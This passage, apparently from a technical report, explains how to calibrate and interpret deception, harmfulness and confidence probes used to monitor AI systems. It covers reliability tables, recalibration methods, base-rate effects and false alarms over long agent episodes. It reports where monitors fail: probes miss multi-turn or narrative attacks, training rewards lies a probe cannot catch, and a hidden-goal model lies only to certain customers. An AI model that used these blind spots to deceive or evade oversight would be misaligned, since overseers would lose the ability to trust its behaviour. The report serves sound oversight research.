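### A reliability table, worked by hand

The usual test groups cases with similar scores and compares each group's average score with its share of positive cases. Suppose a deception probe scores 200 answers, and a careful check finds that 40 of them are lies.

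| Score range | Answers | Average score | Lies | Share of lies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 100 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 40 | 0.30 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20 | 0.70 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 20 | 0.90 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group. With *N* cases in all, and *n* cases, average score *s* and positive share *r* in each group:

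ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |*s* − *r*|

Here that is (100 × 0.06 + 40 × 0.15 + 60 × 0.20) / 200 = 0.12.

The Brier score needs no groups. It counts each lie as *y* = 1 and each honest answer as *y* = 0, and averages the squared distance between score and outcome:

Brier = (1 / *N*) × Σ (score − *y*)²

A lie that scores 0.90 adds 0.01 to the sum, while an honest answer with the same score adds 0.81. If every answer scored its group's average, the Brier score would be 0.13. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

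If a display replaced the probe's scores with 0.20 for every answer, all 200 answers would fall into one group. The group's average score and share of lies would both be 0.20, so ECE would be 0, a perfect result, even though the display couldn't show which answers are lies. Its Brier score would be 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16, worse than the probe's 0.13. For this reason, Afrin and Shihab rely mainly on the Brier score and a similar measure, log loss.

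A standard formula, the Murphy decomposition, shows where the difference comes from. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses it to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's average score and its share of lies, weighted by group size, and lower is better. Resolution measures how far the groups' shares of lies differ from the overall 20%, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how common lies are. The probe has a reliability of 0.018, a resolution of 0.048 and an uncertainty of 0.160, so its Brier score is 0.018 − 0.048 + 0.160 = 0.130. The constant display has zero reliability error but also zero resolution. Perfect recalibration would remove the probe's 0.018 and lower its Brier score to 0.112, but any further improvement would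 need a better probe.

ECE also depends on where the group boundaries fall, so the same study reports a smoothed version instead. Estimates from small groups are also noisy. In the table's last row, 14 of the 20 answers are lies, or 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%.

Errors can also cancel out when different types of cases are pooled in one calibration table. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes a model with an ECE of 0.073 over 1,065 items. Its ECE was 0.143 when measured separately for each question type and then averaged. The model was underconfident by 0.05 on one type and overconfident by 0.22 on another. A display of its scores would have badly misled an overseer who mostly saw the second type, despite the respectable overall ECE.

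ECE also doesn't distinguish scores that are too high from those that are too low. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), on detecting an irregular heart rhythm, points out that the same ECE can have very different consequences, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Every score group in the table overstates the risk, which would waste an overseer's time. A probe that understated it by the same amounts would have the same ECE but let more lies through.

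### Three corrections and their limits

The three common corrections convert the old score into a new one, and all of them require labelled cases that were not used to train the probe. Two of them work on the total that the probe computed before the logistic function, σ, converted it to a score between 0 and 1. The logit function, logit(*s*) = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)), recovers that total from the score *s*, and σ converts the corrected total back into a score.

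*Temperature scaling* fits a single number, *T*:

new score = σ(logit(*s*) / *T*)

Temperature scaling with *T* = 2 changes a score of 0.9 to 0.75 and a score of 0.1 to 0.25. This helps when scores are too extreme. A score of 0.5 stays the same at any *T*, so temperature scaling can't correct scores that are all too high, and it never changes a decision that uses 0.5 as the threshold.

*Platt scaling* fits two numbers, a slope *a* and a shift *b*:

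new score = σ(*a* × logit(*s*) + *b*)

With *a* = 1 and *b* = −2.2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.5 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.1. The shift can therefore correct a probe whose scores are generally too high or too low. But Platt scaling always uses an S-shaped curve, so it will fit badly if the true relation between score and outcome has another shape.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that the chance of a lie never falls as the score rises. It sorts the cases by score and fits the best step function that never decreases. Suppose the third group in the table had contained 2 lies instead of 6. Its share of lies would be 0.10, below the second group's 0.15, so isotonic regression would merge the two groups and give both the value 8/60, or 0.13. The method can fit almost any rising curve, but with few labels it also fits random variation in the data.

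There is no agreed minimum number of labels. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite-image models, sets aside 400 cases to fit the temperature alone. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, had about 100. They trained probes on four open language models to tell correct medical answers from incorrect ones, and measured calibration for each model in four writing styles. The raw scores had an average ECE of 0.341; values below 0.05 usually count as good. Platt scaling reduced the average to 0.135 and isotonic regression to 0.234, both still well above 0.05. Platt scaling, the simpler method, did better with so few labels.

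The raw scores were probably poor in part because each probe had thousands of weights and about 800 training examples. A probe like that can separate its training examples almost completely, which pushes its scores towards 0 and 1.

None of the three methods can rank a lie above an honest answer that the probe scored higher. Isotonic regression can give two answers the same score, but it can't reverse their order. A lie that the probe scored at 0.05 will still be among the safest-looking answers after recalibration, though the percentage shown may be more accurate for the group as a whole.

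Recalibration can also do damage. In Afrin and Shihab's experiments, a fifth of the Platt fits had a slope below 0.01, which turns almost every score into the same number, as a constant display does. Changing the scores also means reconsidering the threshold. In another test, they recalibrated scores but kept accepting answers at 0.5 or above. The share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the average loss from the decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

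### What happens when the data change

The most dramatic example comes from probes on a video model rather than deception probes. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) trained linear probes to detect whether the model had already been shown the footage needed to answer a question, using labels derived from timestamps of the relevant moments. On three test sets similar to the training data, ECE was between 0.10 and 0.14, which the researchers already considered too high for a deployed system to rely on the probe alone.

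A probe fitted on 3,059 video windows, 69% of which contained the evidence, was then applied unchanged to an outside benchmark where only 13% of 3,913 windows did. It kept most of its ranking ability, with an AUROC of 0.748, about 90% of what a probe trained on the new benchmark achieved. But its scores were far too high, averaging 0.94, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.808. The probe called 99.3% of windows ready and was right 13.8% of the time.

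Comparing the average score with the true share is a simple way to catch such a failure. In those figures, the average score exceeded the true share by 0.94 − 0.13 = 0.81, which accounts for the entire ECE, so the scores must have been too high in every group. Afrin and Shihab prove that calibration error can never be smaller than this difference. A large difference is therefore enough to reject a display, although a small one doesn't prove that the display is well calibrated.

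Ben-Ami and colleagues refitted only the probe's cutoff, using eight labelled videos, which raised accuracy to 86.5%. Answering "not ready" every time would have scored 86.9%. The new cutoff stopped the probe from calling nearly everything ready, but the probe's remaining value was in how it ranked cases. On five other test sets, where half the cases were positive, accuracy with the original cutoff was already within 0.8 percentage points of accuracy with the best one, and refitting made it slightly worse. An operator has to know how common positives are to tell which situation applies.

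The Gemini probes, used as safety monitors, show a similar problem. Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold on short prompts and then tested it on other kinds of input. The table gives the share of cyberattack requests that each monitor missed. The last column gives the results for a language model used as a classifier, which has no adjustable threshold.

| Type of attack | Linear probe, mean pooling | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
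|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompt | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Built up over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten as a narrative | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe handles long inputs well, but it missed about three times as many attacks spread over several turns as attacks in short prompts, even though its training data included multi-turn conversations. It also raised false alarms on 11.5% of harmless conversations about security, compared with 6.7% for short prompts. Training on long prompts instead of short ones reduced the share of long attacks that one probe design missed from 87.9% to 1.3%, but it required 22 times the resources.

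These are error rates at a threshold, so they don't give an ECE, but they make it unlikely that a percentage fitted on short prompts would be accurate elsewhere. A clear reading on a multi-turn conversation is weaker evidence than the same reading on a short prompt, and the overseer couldn't tell this from the number alone.

Afrin and Shihab tested whether a correction fitted in one setting works in another. They studied 13 language models acting as judges, each asked to state the probability that an answer was correct. These scores are stated confidence, not probe readings, but the corrections are the same. The tasks covered eight areas, including maths, summarising and code. For each judge, the researchers fitted a correction on one area and tested it on another, 1,176 times in all.

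In the main set of 448 transfers, the raw scores had an ECE of 0.393. Platt scaling fitted on the old area barely changed it (0.371) and made the Brier score worse in 34% of transfers. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new area reduced ECE to 0.254 and did harm in 9%. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of local labels, because the method changed as well as the labels. Temperature scaling fitted on the old area did harm in 13% of transfers, and both the 9% and 13% figures have wide uncertainty. The advantage of local labels was clearer for four stronger judges. Platt scaling fitted on another area made their scores worse on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 local labels improved them.

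An ECE of 0.254 is still far too high for a score displayed as a percentage. Sixteen labels can improve a score without making it trustworthy, and they can't prove that it is trustworthy. Afrin and Shihab's formal test for a failed transfer needs at least 1,266 labels per area to keep the sampling margin on each average within 0.05.

They also show why unlabelled data can't replace local labels without further assumptions. Two settings can have inputs and scores that look identical, even though 25% of cases are positive in one and 75% in the other. A method that uses no labels must give the same estimate of that share in both, so it will be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them.

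Adding a safety margin instead would not reliably work, because scores can be too high or too low. The video probe's scores were much too high. *RoboJev* (2026), which describes a model that judges whether a robot has completed its task, reports an ECE of 0.032 on familiar robots and 0.148 in unseen settings, where the scores were often too low.

Some scores do stay calibrated. On one set of community recordings, the robot judge's ECE was 0.027, slightly lower than on its main data. Linear probes can also be well calibrated. In a small check, *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Quaremba, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports ECEs from 0.000 to 0.010 for linear probes on four parts of a benchmark. The task may explain much of this result, since human and machine text separate cleanly in the activations, and a probe that gives scores near 0 or 1 and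 is nearly always right will automatically have a low ECE. Deception probes lack this combination of clean separation and near-perfect accuracy.

### What confidence probes predict

Percentages are most promising for confidence, because someone can usually check whether an answer was right. But confidence probes differ in what they are built to predict. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two targets: whether a single answer is correct, and how often the model gets the question right over 50 attempts. If 30 attempts succeed, the second target is 0.6, whether or not the answer on the screen is correct.

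Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, distinguish two further meanings a score can have. When a model reviews a program, a probe can predict whether the program works or whether the model's verdict on it is right. These predictions should differ when the model correctly rejects a faulty program. If a display put "confidence 0.9" beside that program, an overseer could mistake confidence in the verdict for confidence in the program and approve broken code.

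A score can also be calibrated without correctness labels. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) ask the model each calibration question twice and record only whether the two answers agree. A probe on the model's last activations learns to predict agreement, and isotonic regression then calibrates the probe's score on further pairs. One pair is weak evidence about a single question, but over many questions with similar scores, the share of agreeing pairs estimates how consistent the model is. After calibration, the system needs only one answer to produce a score.

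A consistent answer can still be wrong. Zollo and colleagues show that the calibration error for correctness is at most the error for consistency plus the typical difference between consistency and correctness at that score. Their method comes with a guarantee only for the consistency error. They report much better calibration across five tasks and nine models, which suggests that the difference was often small, but it won't always be. On Wang's questions about company filings, many answers were wrong even though all eight further samples agreed with them, and a score trained on agreement would tend to rate such answers highly.

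The guarantee also improves slowly with more calibration questions. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the bound on the error is inversely proportional to the sixth root of the number of questions, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many.

### Confidence probes against cheaper signals

Some alternatives to a confidence probe need no access to activations. One is token probability, the probability the model gave to the words it wrote. Another is stated confidence, the number the model gives when asked how confident it is. A third combines the two by asking the model whether its answer is correct and measuring the probability it gives to "Yes".

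In the medical study, AUROC was 6 to 11 points higher for the probes than for two output signals, the uncertainty of the model's word choices and the agreement between repeated answers. But the probes only matched the probability of "Yes". This weakens the case for building a probe, because the "Yes" probability comes from the same run of the model and needs no training.

Campos and colleagues found a larger advantage in one setting. They trained a probe on a small part of the activations, chosen because changing it changes the model's verdict. For Qwen3-Coder, a coding model, the probe's AUROC exceeded that of output confidence by 0.11 on familiar data and by 0.09 on a new programming language. The advantage did not carry over consistently to a second model or to a new benchmark.

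Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, tested the narrower question of whether an irrelevant detail in a physics problem would reduce the model's confidence in the right answer. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.760 and a Brier score of 0.204, against 0.727 and 0.214 for a classifier based on the model's output uncertainty. The researchers treat the two as equal. A constant prediction would have had a Brier score of about 0.25 on that data, so both signals are useful but modest.

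Stated confidence is the weakest alternative here, as the judges' raw ECE of 0.393 suggests. One judge also failed to give a usable number 21% of the time. In the video study, which offers a more direct comparison, the main model could answer that there was not enough evidence yet, but it chose that option for only 9.7% of the windows where this was true and 3.8% of those where it wasn't. A probe on the same kind of model separated the two kinds of window fairly well. Models' internals may therefore contain useful information about uncertainty that their answers don't express, but a designer should check whether the "Yes" probability already captures it.

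How well a probe transfers depends on how the new data differ from the data it was trained on. The medical probes lost about 0.10 AUROC when the researchers rewrote the questions as patient messages, clinical notes or casual posts, and about 0.03 on new medical specialties. They lost 0.12 on one new set of exam questions and 0.21 on another. The researchers converted the second set to the original question format and found that format did not explain the drop, which suggests that the probes had partly learned patterns specific to one dataset.

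Moving a probe to a different model is even harder, because the numbers in one model's activations don't correspond to those in another's. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) addresses this by describing each case by its similarity to several hundred shared examples. On science questions, moving a probe to another model lowered its AUROC only slightly, from 99.4% to 99.2%. On questions designed to attract common misconceptions, AUROC fell from 89.1% to 72.5%. The study measures ranking and recall, not calibration, so a company that moved a probe this way would still have to calibrate it from scratch.

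### Deception and harmfulness probes

Published calibration figures for deception probes are hard to find. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues mainly report AUROC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate, and Cooney and colleagues mostly report balanced accuracy. The main results for FIBS also concern ranking and detection. None of these measures shows how often an answer with a score of 0.8 is a lie.

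For the FIBS score, Hollinsworth and colleagues use the difference between a "Yes" and a "No" reading because the context biases each reading. A single raw reading of 0.7 may therefore mean different things in two conversations. The difference between readings is not a probability until someone fits it to outcomes.

Some papers use "calibration" for something other than making a score of 0.8 correspond to an 80% probability, so readers also need to check what a paper means by the word. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) uses "calibration data" for the examples that define its deception probe, which in one case are two pairs of yes-or-no statements. Bakker and Louizos use "calibrated" for a procedure that picks the best probe to transfer.

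For harmfulness, the closest evidence comes from the high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues, who plotted calibration curves for their three best designs. Calibration varied between datasets and was poor on two. On one, the groups of examples were probably too small to give a stable curve. On the other, a mental health dataset, the probes seemed not to have learned what made a conversation high-stakes. Most curves showed the probes underestimating the stakes, which is dangerous if an overseer treats a low score as permission to proceed. The curves also compared the probes' scores with ratings from another language model, GPT-4o, so even a perfect curve would only have shown agreement with that model.

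Figures for deception are lacking partly because the examples are hard to label. A company can build a reliability table for a harmfulness score by paying reviewers to label the requests. But nobody can reliably label hidden deception, since it is often unclear which examples are truly deceptive, a
 problem Smith and colleagues raised. Tests on specially trained models can show that a probe detects some lies, but not what percentage of responses with a given score are lies in an ordinary deployment.

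### Checks before a percentage appears

At present, a percentage is defensible for some confidence scores, possible for harmfulness scores with local testing, and unsupported for general deception scores. Whoever approves a display should require the following checks and leave out the percent sign if any fails.

1. *Define the event.* "80%" needs an ending, such as "of answers with this score were wrong when a reviewer checked them". If nobody can determine the outcome, there is nothing to calibrate against.
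2. *Use cases from the actual setting.* They should come from the same model version, system prompt, pooling rule and kind of traffic, and be chosen without regard to their scores. Otherwise, the low-scoring cases that an overseer will most often approve may be missing from the test.
3. *Fit and test on different cases.* A flexible correction can look perfect on the labels used to fit it. Several turns of the same conversation should stay together on one side of the split.
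4. *Inspect the reliability table, with counts.* With 100 cases in a group and half of them positive, the 95% margin is about ten percentage points either way. Reducing it to five takes nearly 400. Rare behaviour needs separate treatment, because even a large sample may contain very few positives.
5. *Repeat the table for the groups that matter.* Long inputs, multi-turn conversations, different languages and different tasks each need their own check, since one correction for all of them can leave large errors in both directions.
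6. *Compare the Brier score with a constant prediction and with the model's own output signals.* The score should beat the constant clearly. If the probability of "Yes" does just as well, the probe may not be worth displaying.
7. *Reset the alarm threshold after recalibration.* Then measure recall and false alarms again at the new threshold, because the figures from before the correction no longer describe what the overseer will see.
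8. *Keep comparing the average score with the observed rate.* A small random sample of recent cases, labelled by reviewers, is enough to reveal a failure like the video probe's. If the two averages move well apart, the percentage should come off the screen until someone has recalibrated it.

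## Working out what a high or low reading means when the behaviour is rare

A score can pass every calibration check and still be calibrated for only one base rate, the share of cases in which the behaviour occurs. Whoever assembles the training data chooses its base rate, and in FIBS exactly half of the transcripts contain a lie. In ordinary use, lies may occur in only one transcript in 10,000, and the chance of a lie at a score of 0.90 is then far below 90%.

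### Correcting a score for the base rate

The correction is simplest in odds. A probability of 0.90 is the same as odds of 0.90/0.10, or 9 to 1. Bayes' theorem then gives

corrected odds = odds from the score × (odds of a lie in use / odds of a lie in training)

Half of the training transcripts contain lies, so the training odds of a lie are 1. The odds in use are 1/9,999. A score of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9, so the corrected odds are 9 × 1/9,999, or about 0.0009. Only about one in 1,100 transcripts with that score (0.09%) would contain a lie. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the same correction for classifiers with any number of classes.

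The formula assumes that the score was calibrated on the training mix and that only the mix has changed, so that lies and honest answers each get the same spread of scores in use as in training. These assumptions can fail badly, as they did for the video probe in the previous section. It moved from data with 69% positives to data with 13%, where its scores averaged 0.94. The correction lowers 0.94 to 0.51, which is still about four times the actual 13%, so something besides the base rate must have changed.

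AUROC does not reflect any of this, because the correction does not change the order of the scores. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly stops 1% of harmless interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of the defence's interventions are correct. If 0.1% are attacks, the figure falls to 8.3%, although the AUROC is the same. Getting back to about 47% would require cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.1%.

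### A million transcripts

Suppose a company runs a probe over a million transcripts, 100 of which contain a lie. The probe flags 94% of the lies and 2% of the honest transcripts, as the FIBS probe did with the Bird Labs model's denials in the enterprise tier. The second column repeats the calculation with the free-tier recall of 2%.

| | Recall 94% | Recall 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Lies flagged | 94 | 2 |
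| Honest transcripts flagged | 19,998 | 19,998 |
| Lies with a clear reading | 6 | 98 |
| Honest transcripts with a clear reading | 979,902 | 979,902 |
| Chance of a lie after a flag | 1 in 214 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of a lie after a clear reading | 1 in 163,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

With 94% recall, a lie is about 47 times as likely after a flag as before it, although more than 99% of flags are still false alarms. After a clear reading, a lie is about 16 times less likely than before. With 2% recall, the risk after either reading is one in 10,000, the same as before the reading.

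The gauge is green about 98% of the time in both cases. Counting the flags wouldn't distinguish them either, because the totals, 20,092 and 20,000, differ by only 92, while the number of false alarms varies randomly with a standard deviation of about 140.

The same problem arises in computer security and lie detection. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems that detect computer break-ins. The closest precedent is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which compares two hypothetical groups of 10,000 people. Both groups take a lie detector test with an accuracy index (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.90, which is better than the Council expected of real polygraphs. The first group consists of criminal suspects, half of them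 guilty, and 83% to 98% of those who fail the test are guilty, depending on the threshold. The second consists of security employees, ten of them spies, and 95% to 99.5% of those who fail are innocent. The Council found that the base rate mattered far more than the threshold or the accuracy of the test.

Reported performance can therefore look good only because of the base rate used to calculate it. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting a model's unethical actions before it takes them, assumes that 8% of cases are bad. It counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of bad cases and at least 70% of its flags are right. If one in 10,000 cases were bad instead, a monitor that only just met this standard at the 8% rate would be right about 0.27% of the time when it flagged a case.

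One remedy is to use the score where there is already some reason for suspicion. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, which raises the base rate among the cases checked. But this mainly helps overseers interpret flags, and a reading that raises no flag usually matters more for sign-off.

### The rule for clear readings

Let *p* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Out of *N* transcripts, *N* × *p* × (1 − *r*) contain a lie and get a clear reading, while *N* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) are honest and get one. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds of a lie after a clear reading:

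odds after a clear reading = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*) / (1 − *f*)

The first fraction is the prior odds, and the second is the factor by which a clear reading multiplies them. In the example with 94% recall, the second fraction is 0.06/0.98, or about 0.061. With 2% recall it is 0.98/0.98, or 1, so a clear reading leaves the odds unchanged. The same reasoning shows that a flag multiplies the odds by *r*/*f*.

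When false alarms are rare, 1 − *f* is close to 1, so the value of a clear reading depends almost entirely on recall. The FIBS probe's median recall across the eight hidden goals was 40%. A clear reading would therefore multiply the risk by 0.60/0.98, or 0.61, lowering it from one in 10,000 to about one in 16,300. That is probably a much smaller reduction than most people would expect from a green light.

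When Cooney and colleagues corrected the threshold of an earlier probe, its recall fell from 96% to 73.2%. By the same rule, at a false-positive rate of 1%, a clear reading divides the odds by less than 4 with the corrected recall, rather than by about 25 with the original recall.

These figures are averages over all readings below the threshold. A score far below the threshold is usually more reassuring than one just below it, but a gauge that shows green for both hides the difference.

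### Long episodes and stricter thresholds

The million-transcript example has one reading per transcript, but a monitor for agents may produce a reading at every step. If each harmless step has a probability *f* of causing a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With *f* at 1% and 100 steps, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Episodes this long are realistic. Nemotron-3 Ultra, one of the agents in the BashArena tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, averaged about 94 steps per episode.

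"A 1% false-positive rate" therefore means little unless the reader knows what it is 1% of. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false-alarm risk as the chance that a safe sequence sets off an alarm at one or more steps. This is the more useful figure for an overseer who approves whole episodes.

Real steps aren't independent, so 63% is only a guide. If false alarms cluster in a few unusual episodes, fewer episodes are affected, and in the extreme case only 1% are. To find the actual share, operators have to count alarms over whole harmless episodes. Repeated readings can also help, since a probe that misses a hidden side task at one step may catch it at the next.

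Keeping the chance of a false alarm to 1% over 100 independent steps would require a rate of about 0.01% per step. Such a low rate is hard to measure. The SHADE-Arena test on the largest Qwen model included 16,896 harmless steps, which at that rate would produce fewer than two false alarms on average.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers recall. The table gives the per-step recall that Hollinsworth and colleagues measured for one probe on that Qwen model, then how each reading changes the odds.

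| False-positive rate | Recall | A flag multiplies the odds by | A clear reading divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.6% | 19 | 15 |
| 2% | 83.3% | 42 | 5.9 |
| 1% | 73.0% | 73 | 3.7 |

A stricter threshold makes a flag stronger evidence that the behaviour occurred, but makes a clear reading weaker evidence that it didn't. An operator who raises the threshold to spare reviewers from false alarms therefore weakens the clear readings that people rely on for sign-off, while the display shows more of them. How much a clear reading tells reviewers also depends on the model. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the same probe design caught only 29.1% of the relevant steps at a 1% false-positive rate, so a clear reading divided the odds of the behaviour by only 1.4.

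Some monitors produce too many false positives even at their strictest usable threshold. When Hollinsworth and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol as a text monitor on BashArena, it gave 4.6% to 11.9% of harmless steps the highest possible score, counting requests that its provider blocked. Getting its false-positive rate down to 1% would therefore require a threshold so high that the monitor would flag nothing.

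### Recall on lies that nobody arranged

All these calculations assume that recall is known, but researchers have measured it mostly on lies they induced through instructions or special training. Lies that arise on their own may be harder to detect.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the FIBS group, shows how far recall can fall when the lies change. It used a probe to decide which of a model's answers needed expensive review during training. In one set of tests, the probe's threshold was set to flag 99% of the lies in a prepared dataset. Training then tended to reward lies that the probe missed, because a simulated cheap reviewer usually preferred them to the truth. In the trained models' answers, the rate of undetected deception was 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for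 one with 405 billion, so the probe flagged at most 66% and 86% of the new lies, respectively. Even at 86% recall, a clear reading divides the odds of a lie by no more than about 7, compared with up to 100 at 99% recall.

The way researchers select test cases can also raise recall. For its hidden-goal tests, FIBS kept only the lies that a second model could identify from the written reasoning. This made the labels more reliable but left out any lie the model told without reasoning about it in writing. Cooney and colleagues selected their cases similarly. They also note that nobody had trained their models to evade the detectors. A model under pressure to hide its lies could be harder to catch.

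Smith and colleagues explain why the obvious solution, measuring recall on natural lies, is difficult. Deceptive-looking behaviour in real use often has more possible explanations than behaviour in a controlled test, so it can be even harder to label. Current models also may not deceive strategically in natural settings at all. Smith and colleagues accept that a probe trained on simple lies might work on the dangerous ones, but point out that there is currently no way to test this.

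Polygraph research had a similar gap. *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (National Academies, 2002) reports that much of the evidence for polygraphs came from investigations of specific, known events such as crimes. The National Research Council expected polygraphs to be somewhat less accurate in screening, where examiners have no known event to ask about, and advised the US government not to rely on them for screening.

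### A range for the remaining risk

An estimate of the remaining risk therefore has to allow for uncertainty about recall and the base rate. The false-positive rate, *f*, is less of a problem. If nearly all traffic is honest, *f* is close to the share of ordinary traffic that the probe flags, and small errors in it barely change the odds after a clear reading.

For the same reason, the share of flags is a poor guide to the base rate. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) gives a medical example in which 1% of people have antibodies but 1.9% test positive, because the test is imperfect. If recall and the false-positive rate are known, a simple formula corrects for this:

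base rate = (share flagged − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In the million-transcript example with 94% recall, this is (0.020092 − 0.02)/0.92, which correctly gives one in 10,000. But assuming a false-positive rate of 1.9% would give about one in 840, and assuming 2.1% would give a negative number. When lies are much rarer than false alarms, a tiny error in *f* produces a large error in the estimate. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (Toulis, 2020) found that when the error rates were unknown, the plausible range for prevalence was often too wide to support definite conclusions.

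Operational records can suggest how rare visible problems are. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 sessions, fewer than one in 10,000, triggered moderate-severity alerts. Many of these alerts came during deliberate tests, and no real session triggered the highest level. However, the count leaves out whatever the monitor missed, so it doesn't set an upper limit on the true rate.

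An overseer can set a low and a high value for each unknown instead of a single value. The risk after a clear reading rises with the base rate and falls with recall, so the worst case combines the highest base rate with the lowest recall, and the best case uses the lowest base rate and the highest recall. Medical statisticians use the same method. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) covers the case where a clinician can give only a range for the chance of disease before the test. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) covers uncertain recall for a test with no false positives.

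The table applies this to a probe with a 2% false-positive rate. Each entry is the chance that a transcript with a clear reading contains a lie.

| Base rate | Recall 2% | Recall 40% | Recall 94% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 163,000 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 16,300 | 1 in 163,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,630 | 1 in 16,300 |

An overseer who can't rule out any of these values has to report a range from one in 1,000 to one in 1.6 million. The worst case equals the highest base rate, because a probe with 2% recall provides no information. The range is very wide, but any single figure inside it would depend on an untested assumption.

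Checking a random sample of transcripts with clear readings can lower the upper estimate of how often such transcripts contain lies, without an estimate of recall or the base rate. If reviewers examine *n* of them and find no lies, the 95% upper limit on that rate is about 3/*n*. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 transcripts, and reviewers can count only the lies they recognise.

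### Approving one model

A stream of transcripts has a base rate, even if nobody knows it, but a company deciding whether to release one model may have no base rate to use. There is no record of how often comparable models turned out to have a particular hidden goal. The National Research Council could at least set rough bounds on the rate of spies from experience, such as the FBI's history of one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents.

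Collecting more transcripts from the same model doesn't solve this. If a probe had 40% recall and its errors were independent, ten clear readings in a row would divide the odds of a hidden goal by about 135. But the errors may share a cause. Someone who questioned the Bird Labs model ten times as a free customer would probably get ten clear readings and learn almost nothing about how it treats enterprise customers.

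Speaker verification systems, which check whether a voice belongs to a particular person, also have to work without a known base rate. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains that these systems commonly report a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under each of two explanations. The user then combines this ratio with their own prior odds. For a clear reading, the likelihood ratio is (1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*), the same fraction as in the rule above. A display used to approve a single model could show this ratio as a range, without stating a probability that the model has a hidden goal.

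An overseer can also work backwards from the confidence they need, such as the 95% in Cooney and colleagues' "strong hope". With 94% recall and 2% false positives, one clear reading is enough if the overseer initially put the chance of the behaviour at 46% or less. If recall falls to 40%, that limit drops to about 8%. At 2% recall it is 5%, which means the overseer must already have been 95% sure before seeing the reading.

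Overseers should record their initial suspicion before they see the reading, because it is a judgement. An overseer who chooses it after seeing green can always choose one low enough to justify approval. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models can't yet scheme. DeepMind had identified ways the argument could fail, but it hadn't quantified the remaining risks or explained why they were acceptable. The review suggests that reviewers estimate the remaining risk themselves before they read the developer's assessment.

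## What people do when they are shown a score

The calculations so far assume that the overseer knows how strong the evidence from a reading is and weighs it accordingly. But experiments suggest that people tend to take a displayed number at face value, especially when they can't check it. Most of these experiments showed people an AI's stated confidence in its own advice. For scores read from activations, the only evidence appears to be the small TalkTuner study and two later experiments by a single team.

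### A confidence figure ten points too high

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest test of whether people notice a wrong score. In the study, 126 participants judged whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone got about 65% right. After participants gave each first answer, the screen showed an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage and a pointer on a coloured bar, and they could then change their answer.

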